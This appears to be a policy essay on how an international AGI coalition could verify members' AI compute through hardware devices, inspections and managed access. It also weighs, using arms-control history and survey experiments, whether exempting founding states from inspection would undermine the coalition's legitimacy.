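Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features in the AI chips. Advanced chips are so complicated that nobody can check a finished one's whole structure without destroying it. A separate device can do one simple job, so an older factory could make it while both sides watched. They think such devices might take only several months of focused work, whereas new chips would take years to replace the old ones.

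### What does each side have to trust?

Farland has to trust that the devices send out nothing except the codes, that Estmark's tests don't secretly include data in their results, and that nobody can break into the neutral centre. A break-in is the hardest to rule out. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND study finding that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The neutral centre would be an especially tempting target because several founders' secrets would pass through it. Sampling helps because Farland would send only a small part of its data at a time.

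Estmark has to trust that the devices cover all the traffic and that Farland hasn't swapped any equipment since the last inspection. AI chips often fail, and a technician who replaces one could change something else at the same time. An inspector might have to attend every repair, and Harack and colleagues don't know how much that would slow down a data centre.

The members also have to agree on what counts as neutral territory. Farland would be reluctant to send its data outside the coalition, while Estmark wouldn't consider Farland's closest ally neutral. Several centres in different countries could repeat the most important checks, so that nobody had to rely on a single host.

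Even with equipment that everyone trusts, the members would still need chip tracking and intelligence to find undeclared data centres.

### How much can a yes or no reveal?

Some information would leak even from a well-built system. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can recover data from the chip, even if it encrypts its work. Average power use over longer periods is much safer to share and still shows roughly how much computing a site has done.

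The answers leak information too. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside a secure part of a computer and answers only true or false. A limit on questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session, the information in 80 yes-or-no answers. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 100 billion sessions. But 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in a million, which might be enough to work out when Farland will finish its next model. Farland would therefore need a say in which questions the auditor answers, as well as how many.

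Daley calls the broader requirement "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the answer they need from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check for itself what they collected, kept and passed on. Human inspectors can't fully meet this standard, because Farland can read their notebooks but can't check what they remember. Devices could come closer, because Farland could keep a copy of every message that left the building, compare it with the agreed format, and ask for proof that the neutral centre had deleted the data.

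Daley points to recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that a whole inspection system could protect a founder's secrets from a hostile government, and Daley still considers that conjecture. Filterability also can't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

There is a nuclear precedent for showing inspectors a result while keeping the underlying measurements secret. In the early 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory built a prototype computer called CIVET that could process classified measurements and display only non-sensitive results. Its designers gave it a single circuit board with limited functions so that others could easily confirm what it did, according to Vanier, Sviridov and Seldiakov. A team of Russian experts then studied its strengths and weaknesses. A device that monitored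 an AI cluster would have to handle far more data and would be harder to keep that simple.

### What could founders use today?

Nvidia already sells part of the technology. Its Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which lets a chip process data while hiding it from whoever runs the machine. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They showed that organisations could inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing that data.

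Harack thinks confidential computing is probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out the United States or China. A founder's ordinary cloud business could therefore be inspected this way fairly soon, but its military computing probably couldn't.

The network devices and the neutral centre need much more work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a complete design with the same aim. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), checks of training records on a jointly trusted cluster still need research before they could resist a determined state.

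Chinese and American researchers have begun to study the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The Oxford scheme has elements of each, since people inspect the hardware, the codes prove which data Farland used, and permanent devices produce the codes. Shih and colleagues warn that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

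A coalition that started next year would have to rely mostly on human inspectors, so the rules for their visits would matter most in the early years.

### Covered warheads and eighteen visits

Managed access lets inspectors check a site while the host covers unrelated secrets. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, used a simple version of this. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

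At a data centre, Farland could similarly cover labels, switch off screens and keep inspectors to a marked route while they counted the racks. A count was enough to check New START's warhead limit, but these inspectors would also need the records.

Negotiators can also write rules that make some visits unnecessary. New START banned both countries from converting missile-defence silos to hold nuclear missiles, so neither had to inspect the other's missile defences. AI founders could likewise agree to keep large clusters of AI chips out of weapons laboratories and command centres. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which would make later inspections less dangerous.

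Harack and colleagues suggest small data centres in shipping containers for armed forces that may need to hide where their computers are. Inspectors would check and seal a container in the open, and the military could then move it anywhere while its devices kept sending codes. Background noise or radio signals might still give away the location, so the idea needs more research.

New START also limited each side to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places with only non-deployed missiles, launchers and bombers. A quota limits how many secrets the host can lose and encourages inspectors to save their visits for the sites that worry them most. Equal quotas suited two countries with similar arsenals. In an AI coalition, 18 visits would be far more than Estmark's one large data centre needs and far too few for Farland.

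Suppose Farland has 60 data centres and inspectors make 18 random visits, spread evenly over the year. A secret 100-day run at one site would overlap with about five visits, so inspectors would have only about an 8% chance of reaching the right building during the run. But if devices had recorded codes at every site, a team could come in December and check what the chips had done in August. Continuous records would let a founder accept fewer visits without making it much easier to cheat.

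### Should inspectors come from an agency or from other founders?

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states nearly always inspected each other, and institutions supplied the inspectors only 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, institutions did so 47.4% of the time.

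Fewer people would have a chance to learn each member's secrets if one agency did the inspections than if members inspected one another. If nine founders each inspected all the others once a year, they would make 72 visits. If 20 entrants joined and did the same, the total would rise to 812. An agency could inspect all 29 members once in 29 visits, and each member would admit one foreign team instead of 28.

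The figures show what governments chose, not necessarily what caught the most cheating or protected the most secrets. Even in the larger treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors slightly less than half the time. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues also found in *Who Watches?* that the number of parties was the main predictor of who inspected. They think credibility may matter too, because institutions played a large role between adversaries.

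An agency might struggle to keep its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A competitor would be very keen to hire an inspector who had learned Farland's training methods. The agency could pay more and ban former inspectors from joining AI companies for a few years, though a long ban would put off good applicants.

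Other founders could send inspectors who already have security clearances, and Farland may already share intelligence with their governments. But those founders' companies compete with Farland's, and Estmark would have to take the inspectors' word. As a compromise, agency staff could choose the sites and samples, and a small team from the other founders could enter the most secret rooms. The team couldn't then skip an embarrassing record that the agency had chosen.

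Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. They note that governments tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. An automatic rule would spare Estmark having to accuse Farland, and would be especially useful if founders could veto requests.

### What if a founder stops admitting inspectors?

When inspections are reciprocal, each side can respond to a refusal by barring the other's inspectors. That threat did not keep inspections going under New START. The United States and Russia agreed to pause visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States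 then withheld its treaty data and barred Russian inspectors from its bases.

NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the State Department could not confirm three years in a row that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, though it had detected no breakout from the treaty's main limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia had offered to observe those limits for another year, but without verification.

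Founders of an AGI project could also fall out over a war or trade dispute unrelated to AI. If Farland expelled inspectors and the others retaliated by doing the same, no founder would be inspected. The members would do better to agree that one refusal doesn't release the rest from inspection. They could punish Farland in another way, such as by withholding the project's next model until it let inspectors return.

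### Testing the methods on founders first

Founders could try these methods on one another before asking entrants to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited the size of underground explosions, but a dispute over verification delayed its ratification. The Americans wanted CORRTEX, an on-site method they considered more accurate, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

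In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was conducted only for the experiment. The experiment exposed some secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* quotes an American participant who had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before.

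On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was judging its own preferred method, and very quickly, so the treaty's ratification in 1990 is better evidence that the trial helped. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* gives much of the credit to the confidence the scientists built, although the general thaw under Gorbachev had made the experiment possible. The leader of the Soviet technical team thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measurements.

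Two founders could begin with a trial on one training run. One might monitor the run with network devices and the other with power meters. The host would secretly divert a tenth of the chips for a month to test which method detected the diversion. A separate team would then try to work out the host's secrets from everything the inspectors had collected. Harack and colleagues propose publishing the designs of some verification tools and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

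Daley recommends joint trials of what each method can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Scientists spent 20 years developing and testing ideas for monitoring the later ban on all nuclear tests. The joint trials would need to be faster, because methods for monitoring AI could be out of date well before 20 years had passed. National AI institutes could supply some of the staff. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that countries with such institutes develop verification capacity together.

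Entrants should be able to send observers and suggest violations for the host to hide. Otherwise, the founders might choose easy tests, and Estmark would learn little about whether the methods could catch a founder that was really trying to cheat.

### One visit to a mixed site

Suppose a Farland data centre has 60,000 H100-equivalents. A bank, a hospital group and an advertising company use 40,000 of them, and the air force uses 20,000. In August the defence ministry secretly takes over 8,000 of the commercial chips for a forbidden training run spread across many sites. The records describe this work as advertising.

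Farland's air force won't let any records of 6,000 of its chips leave the room, so the agency assumes all of them are being used to cheat. Under a limit of 10,000 unaccounted H100-equivalents, Farland may keep the room closed, but that leaves only 4,000 for every other gap and counting error in the country. Farland can protect some military secrets if it accounts for the rest of its chips very accurately.

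An agency team arrives in October and counts the covered racks. It then picks 20 records at random from the commercial chips and 20 from the air force's other 14,000 chips. The neutral centre reruns the commercial work. If the centre isn't secure enough for air force files, a cleared team from other founders can rerun the air force work inside the building and take out only the score.

| Check | What the agency learns | What stays hidden |
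|---|---|---|
| Count of covered racks | There are 60,000 chips, as declared | Labels and cabling |
| Seals and network devices | Nobody has tampered with them | The traffic itself |
| 20 commercial records | Four don't match the declared work | Bank and hospital files, and what the ministry trained |
| 20 air force records | All match | The air force's models and data |
| No check of the 6,000 closed chips | How many there are | What they computed |

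The false records make up a fifth of the commercial work, so 20 samples would catch at least one about 99% of the time. The agency also learns how many chips the air force has at the site, which Farland would probably have preferred to keep secret.

Farland might blame the four failures on a faulty device. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that inspections will deter less cheating if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The members should therefore decide in advance how much more an inspected state must reveal at each stage.

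Here the agency might first test another 200 records. If about a fifth failed again, Farland would have to let the neutral centre examine the program that ran on those chips. If that didn't settle the matter, Farland would have to show the program to two cleared inspectors. The process would have to end with a finding of either error or cheating. An honest founder with a faulty device might have to reveal some real secrets to clear its name, so it would have good reason to test the devices thoroughly before anyone relied on them.

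## Does exempting founders make the coalition less legitimate?

Exempting the United States, or any other country with a large share of the world's AI chips, would weaken the coalition's right to make rules for others. The coalition would probably also lose some support, though no published experiment seems to have tested how people react to such an exemption.

Legitimacy can mean the right to make rules or the support of the people who live under them. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it meets moral principles such as justice and democracy. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people believe that it uses its authority appropriately. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, draw this distinction and then measure only the beliefs. A coalition could be legitimate in one sense but not the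 other, for example if good publicity made an unfair coalition popular.

Beliefs about fairness matter most when inspectors are unlikely to catch violations. If Estmark, the imaginary entrant, has little chance of being caught with its 20,000 hidden chips, it will probably declare them only if it thinks the rules deserve to be obeyed.

### The case against an exemption

The UN Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. On this principle, Farland, the imaginary founder, can't impose duties on Estmark just because Farland is stronger or started earlier. But states can agree to unequal terms. The Charter gives five countries a veto in the Security Council, and almost every government has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets different duties for nuclear and non-nuclear states. If Estmark freely accepts one-sided checks, Farland can reasonably say Estmark has no complaint.

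How freely a country joins depends on what happens if it refuses. Under Forethought's draft, members would cut off AI-related trade with any outside country that wasn't in good standing, and the United States could block a finding of good standing. Because good standing depends on verifiably keeping to the training limit, Estmark would have to accept some kind of check whether or not it joined. If AI came to run much of the world economy, losing that trade would be so damaging that Estmark's decision to sign wouldn't be evidence that it thought the terms fair.

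Another argument is that people who make rules should have to live under them. James Madison argued in 1788 that members of the US House of Representatives would be less likely to pass oppressive laws because the laws would apply to them and their friends. The United States responded to the same incentive in the 1980s, when it cut back its plan for missile inspections after the Soviet Union became willing to accept them. Founders who were exempt from their own checks would lose that incentive.

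Exempting founders may also be inconsistent. Farland justifies inspections by saying that a secret AGI programme would endanger everyone. If that danger justifies searching Estmark's data centres, it also justifies searching Farland's, unless Farland can point to a relevant difference between the two countries.

#### How much hypocrisy can a leading power afford?

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a country with far more power than any other often fails to get its way. Part of the answer is that power works better when it is legitimate, and only others can grant that legitimacy. To gain it, the leading country commits itself to shared ideals and institutions. These later conflict with its interests, so it is tempted to break its own rules. Finnemore argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of its power.

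Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) quotes an essay arguing that many countries are hypocritical, but that American hypocrisy matters more because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built. A founder that wrote the rules for AGI would be in a similar position.

Finnemore also thinks that "judicious hypocrisy" can help a leading power reconcile its ideals with its interests, so the argument doesn't count against every exception. Estmark might complain about a treaty that let Farland keep inspectors out of one weapons laboratory, but it would know what it was agreeing to. An exemption for all of Farland's data centres would be much harder to defend.

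An exemption that Farland states openly may do less damage than a false promise of equal treatment, because Estmark can bargain over it before signing. If Farland agrees to inspections and then turns the inspectors away, Estmark will already have given up its own programme because it trusted the promise.

### When are unequal duties fair?

Founders could reply that fairness doesn't require identical treatment, and climate agreements support that argument. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emission limits only for industrialised countries, which had produced most of the past emissions and could best afford to make cuts.

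But these reasons justified heavier duties for the countries that were richer and had done more to cause the problem. Applied to AI, they would justify the heaviest duties for the United States, which has by far the most AI computing power, so exempting it would reverse the climate principle.

The United States has objected to one-sided duties when it was the one bound by them. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every member to set a target and report on its progress, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. American senators would have little basis for calling Estmark unreasonable if it refused to be the only one inspected.

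Differences in capacity could still justify different procedures. Estmark may have only a few officials who can escort inspectors and answer their questions, so the coalition could give it simpler forms or pay for technical help. Farland has a large AI industry and plenty of engineers, so that justification doesn't apply to it.

Founders may also contribute more than new members. Farland supplies land, chips and money, and could fairly ask for a larger share of the profits, and perhaps of the votes. But its contribution doesn't show that it has kept its promises. A company's largest shareholder may choose most of the directors, but that doesn't entitle it to take money from the company without an audit.

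The strongest reason for unequal checks is that inspectors have limited time and should spend more of it on the countries that pose the most risk. But that risk depends largely on how many chips a country has, as the earlier figures showed, and a founder may have far more than a new member.

A fair rule would therefore depend on something other than when a country joined, such as how many chips it has. Suppose the coalition assigned one inspector-day a year for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. Farland, with 700,000, would get 70 days, and Estmark, with 100,000 declared, would get ten. This is very unequal, but both countries can see the reason, and Estmark would get 70 days too if it had as many chips as Farland. Under a founder's exemption, Estmark would face extra checks however few chips it had and however well it behaved.

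Founders might prefer to base the strictness of checks on how far each member can be trusted. A democracy with independent courts and a free press is probably less able to hide a large programme than a dictatorship, since an employee can talk to a journalist. That could justify fewer inspection visits. But the coalition would have to treat democratic new members the same way, and withdraw this treatment from a founder whose government took over the courts.

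### Could good results make up for unfair rules?

If AGI could cause a catastrophe, preventing one may matter more than treating every member equally. Supporters of an exemption could argue that the United States won't join without one, and that a coalition without the United States would be too weak to control AGI.

Forethought makes a similar argument about membership. It admits that the founding group it proposes is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and says it isn't happy about this. Its defence is that a small group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, when the alternative is one country making all the decisions. Forethought considers its project more legitimate than one run by the United States alone, but less legitimate than one led by the UN. It still prefers its own plan to a UN-led project, which it thinks would be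 less feasible, more likely to require concessions to authoritarian countries, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

The founders on Forethought's list have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the project's equity. Countries in good standing would share 10%, with half divided equally and half by population. India would get about 1% of the project's equity, compared with 52% for the United States, which has a quarter as many people. Countries in good standing would also be promised that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, but the draft gives them no way to check that members keep this promise.

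In an influential 2006 paper, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that an unjust institution can still be legitimate. Their lower standard is that a global institution should respect basic rights, do better than the feasible alternatives, and live up to its own stated procedures and goals. Forethought's project might well meet the second condition if the only alternative were an American monopoly.

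But the feasibility defence covers only the inequalities that the project needs. Forethought uses it to justify the choice of founders and the American majority, but not an exemption from oversight. To justify exempting themselves, the founders would have to show that the United States would otherwise stay out. It might, but it has accepted foreign inspection before, when it let Soviet inspectors live next to a missile factory in Utah.

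Even if an exemption brought the United States in, inspectors would cover no more of the world's chips than if it had stayed out. The other members would gain American money, technology and a share in the project. They would also get an American promise not to train AGI separately, but couldn't verify it. These gains may still be worth having, but they are worth much less than a coalition that can check most of the world's computing power.

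Good results would also be hard to recognise. If no catastrophe happened, Estmark couldn't easily tell whether the project had prevented one or the founders had exaggerated the danger. It could judge better if it knew that the project had paused after a bad safety test and that no founder was running a secret programme. An exempt founder would be asking Estmark to judge it by its results while withholding much of the evidence.

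### What have survey experiments found?

Dellmuth and colleagues tested whether ordinary people care more about how an international organisation makes decisions or about what it achieves. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people rated their confidence in the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 0 to 10. Others first read a short favourable statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Because the researchers assigned the statements at random, they could attribute differences in confidence to them.

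| What people read about the organisation | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| It is good for democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so people cared about both procedure and results. Equal say had the smallest effect. When Dellmuth and colleagues analyzed the UN's security work, the UN's climate work and the IMF separately, equal say had no significant effect in any of the three cases, although the smaller samples made effects harder to detect.

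Judging by these results, people may forgive unequal votes if the project is open, efficient and useful. But an exemption from inspection would also make the project less open, and openness had a larger effect than equal say. The experiment may also understate the damage, because it used only favourable statements and people usually react more strongly to bad news. Learning that Farland refuses inspections could lower confidence more than learning about equal votes raises it.

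Climate surveys come closer to the question of unequal duties. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of agreements whose features varied at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each feature affected support. Lower costs mattered most. Support was also higher when an agreement shared costs according to familiar principles of fairness, included more countries, and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

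People evidently don't insist that every country pay the same. They respond to the reason for the difference, which supports basing checks on the number of chips more than on the date of joining. They also like others to take part. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* describes an April 2019 experiment with 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, in which support for a national carbon tax was higher when other countries adopted one too. Estmark's voters might be more willing to accept inspectors if they visited Farland's data centres too, though a fuel tax affects voters much more directly than a visit to a data centre.

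#### Experiments on AI agreements

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports the largest experiment on AI agreements. In the summer of 2024, they asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China to compare proposed agreements that varied in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how they were enforced and which problems they covered. People strongly preferred broad participation, with up to 160 of the world's 195 countries. They preferred UN-led proposals to those led by the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together, and they wanted some form of enforcement.

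A joint AGI project would start badly on the first two points. The smallest group in the experiment had 40 countries, more than four times as many as Forethought's founding coalition, and a few powerful governments would write the project's rules. Equal checks wouldn't change either fact, but exempting the founders would also weaken enforcement.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety ahead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose international rules than national ones, though the gap was larger for military AI. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans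 had no clear preference. The publics of the two countries with the most computing power would therefore be among the least likely to press their governments to accept foreign inspectors.

Americans aren't hostile to sharing control, though. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would most trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose a listed option picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A president could probably defend joint control to American voters in ordinary times, but might struggle during a crisis with China.

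Who does the inspecting may matter too. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, a survey by Xiaojun Li, found that American and Chinese respondents both trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. If Farland's own officials wrote a clean report on Farland, it would convince few people in a rival country. A report from an independent agency might convince more, although the survey measured general trust, not trust in inspection reports.

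None of these experiments had people compare an agreement that exempts its founders with one that inspects them. Researchers could easily test this by holding the members, costs and benefits constant and varying only who faces inspection and the reason given for any difference.

### Do governments follow public opinion?

Public opinion is a weak guide to what governments will do about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much of the work to companies, was the furthest from what people wanted, even in the United States. Gallego and colleagues say that public opinion may play only a minor role in international AI agreements, but could constrain governments where distrust and nationalism are growing.

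Survey experiments can predict popular votes quite well. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a Swiss study, cites evidence that the results of conjoint experiments closely match those of popular votes. But Switzerland holds referendums often, and few other countries would hold one on a treaty about AI chips. In most other countries, public opinion would matter mainly if parliament had to ratify the agreement or an opposition party could win votes by attacking it.

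Governments' reactions are better evidence. Dellmuth and colleagues cite the political scientist Tana Johnson, who found that international organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states a special say. They also note that many African governments think the International Criminal Court applies a double standard to African leaders. Brazil and Egypt have refused stricter nuclear inspections while the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and Romanian politicians could deflect the EU's criticism by complaining of unfair treatment. The institutions survived in all these cases, but complaints of unfairness made cooperation harder.

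### An alternative in Shanghai

A government that resents one-sided rules can object more effectively if it has another organization to join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November, when China's legislature ratified the agreement.

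China presents WAICO as a fairer way to govern AI. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* describes an emphasis on sovereignty and equality, with each member developing AI to suit its own circumstances. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is nevertheless independent of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026).

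Its voting rules are much more equal than Forethought's. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founders voted, with one vote each, 26 could overrule China. China would need twelve allies to block a decision, whereas the United States would need none to block a major one under Forethought's treaty text. China will have more influence than its single vote suggests, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it, and has promised developing countries training and 5,000 AI research projects.

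However, WAICO doesn't offer reciprocal verification. Its only organs are a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Published summaries of the agreement mention no inspectors, chip register or limit on training runs. Members are equal partly because none of them has to give up much. China and Russia can each have a large AI industry without anyone checking it.

WAICO can't yet replace a joint AGI project, because it doesn't build AGI and a country could presumably belong to both. Indonesia, a WAICO founder, already hosts an American company's data centre in Batam. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, published the views of European experts who worry that Serbia's membership gives WAICO legitimacy, though one of them thinks China has so far aspired to leadership more than achieved it. For now, WAICO mainly gives dissatisfied governments a place to complain together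 and a source of Chinese help if they stay out of an American project.

The founders of an AGI project could hardly match WAICO's voting rules without giving up the American majority. But they could offer evidence, which WAICO lacks, of what the most powerful members are doing with their chips. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that, to Washington, even a sincere safety pledge gives little reassurance without outside verification. Estmark could say the same about an American pledge. If the founders exempted themselves, Estmark would have to take the strongest members' word in either organisation, and only the AGI project would send inspectors to Estmark.
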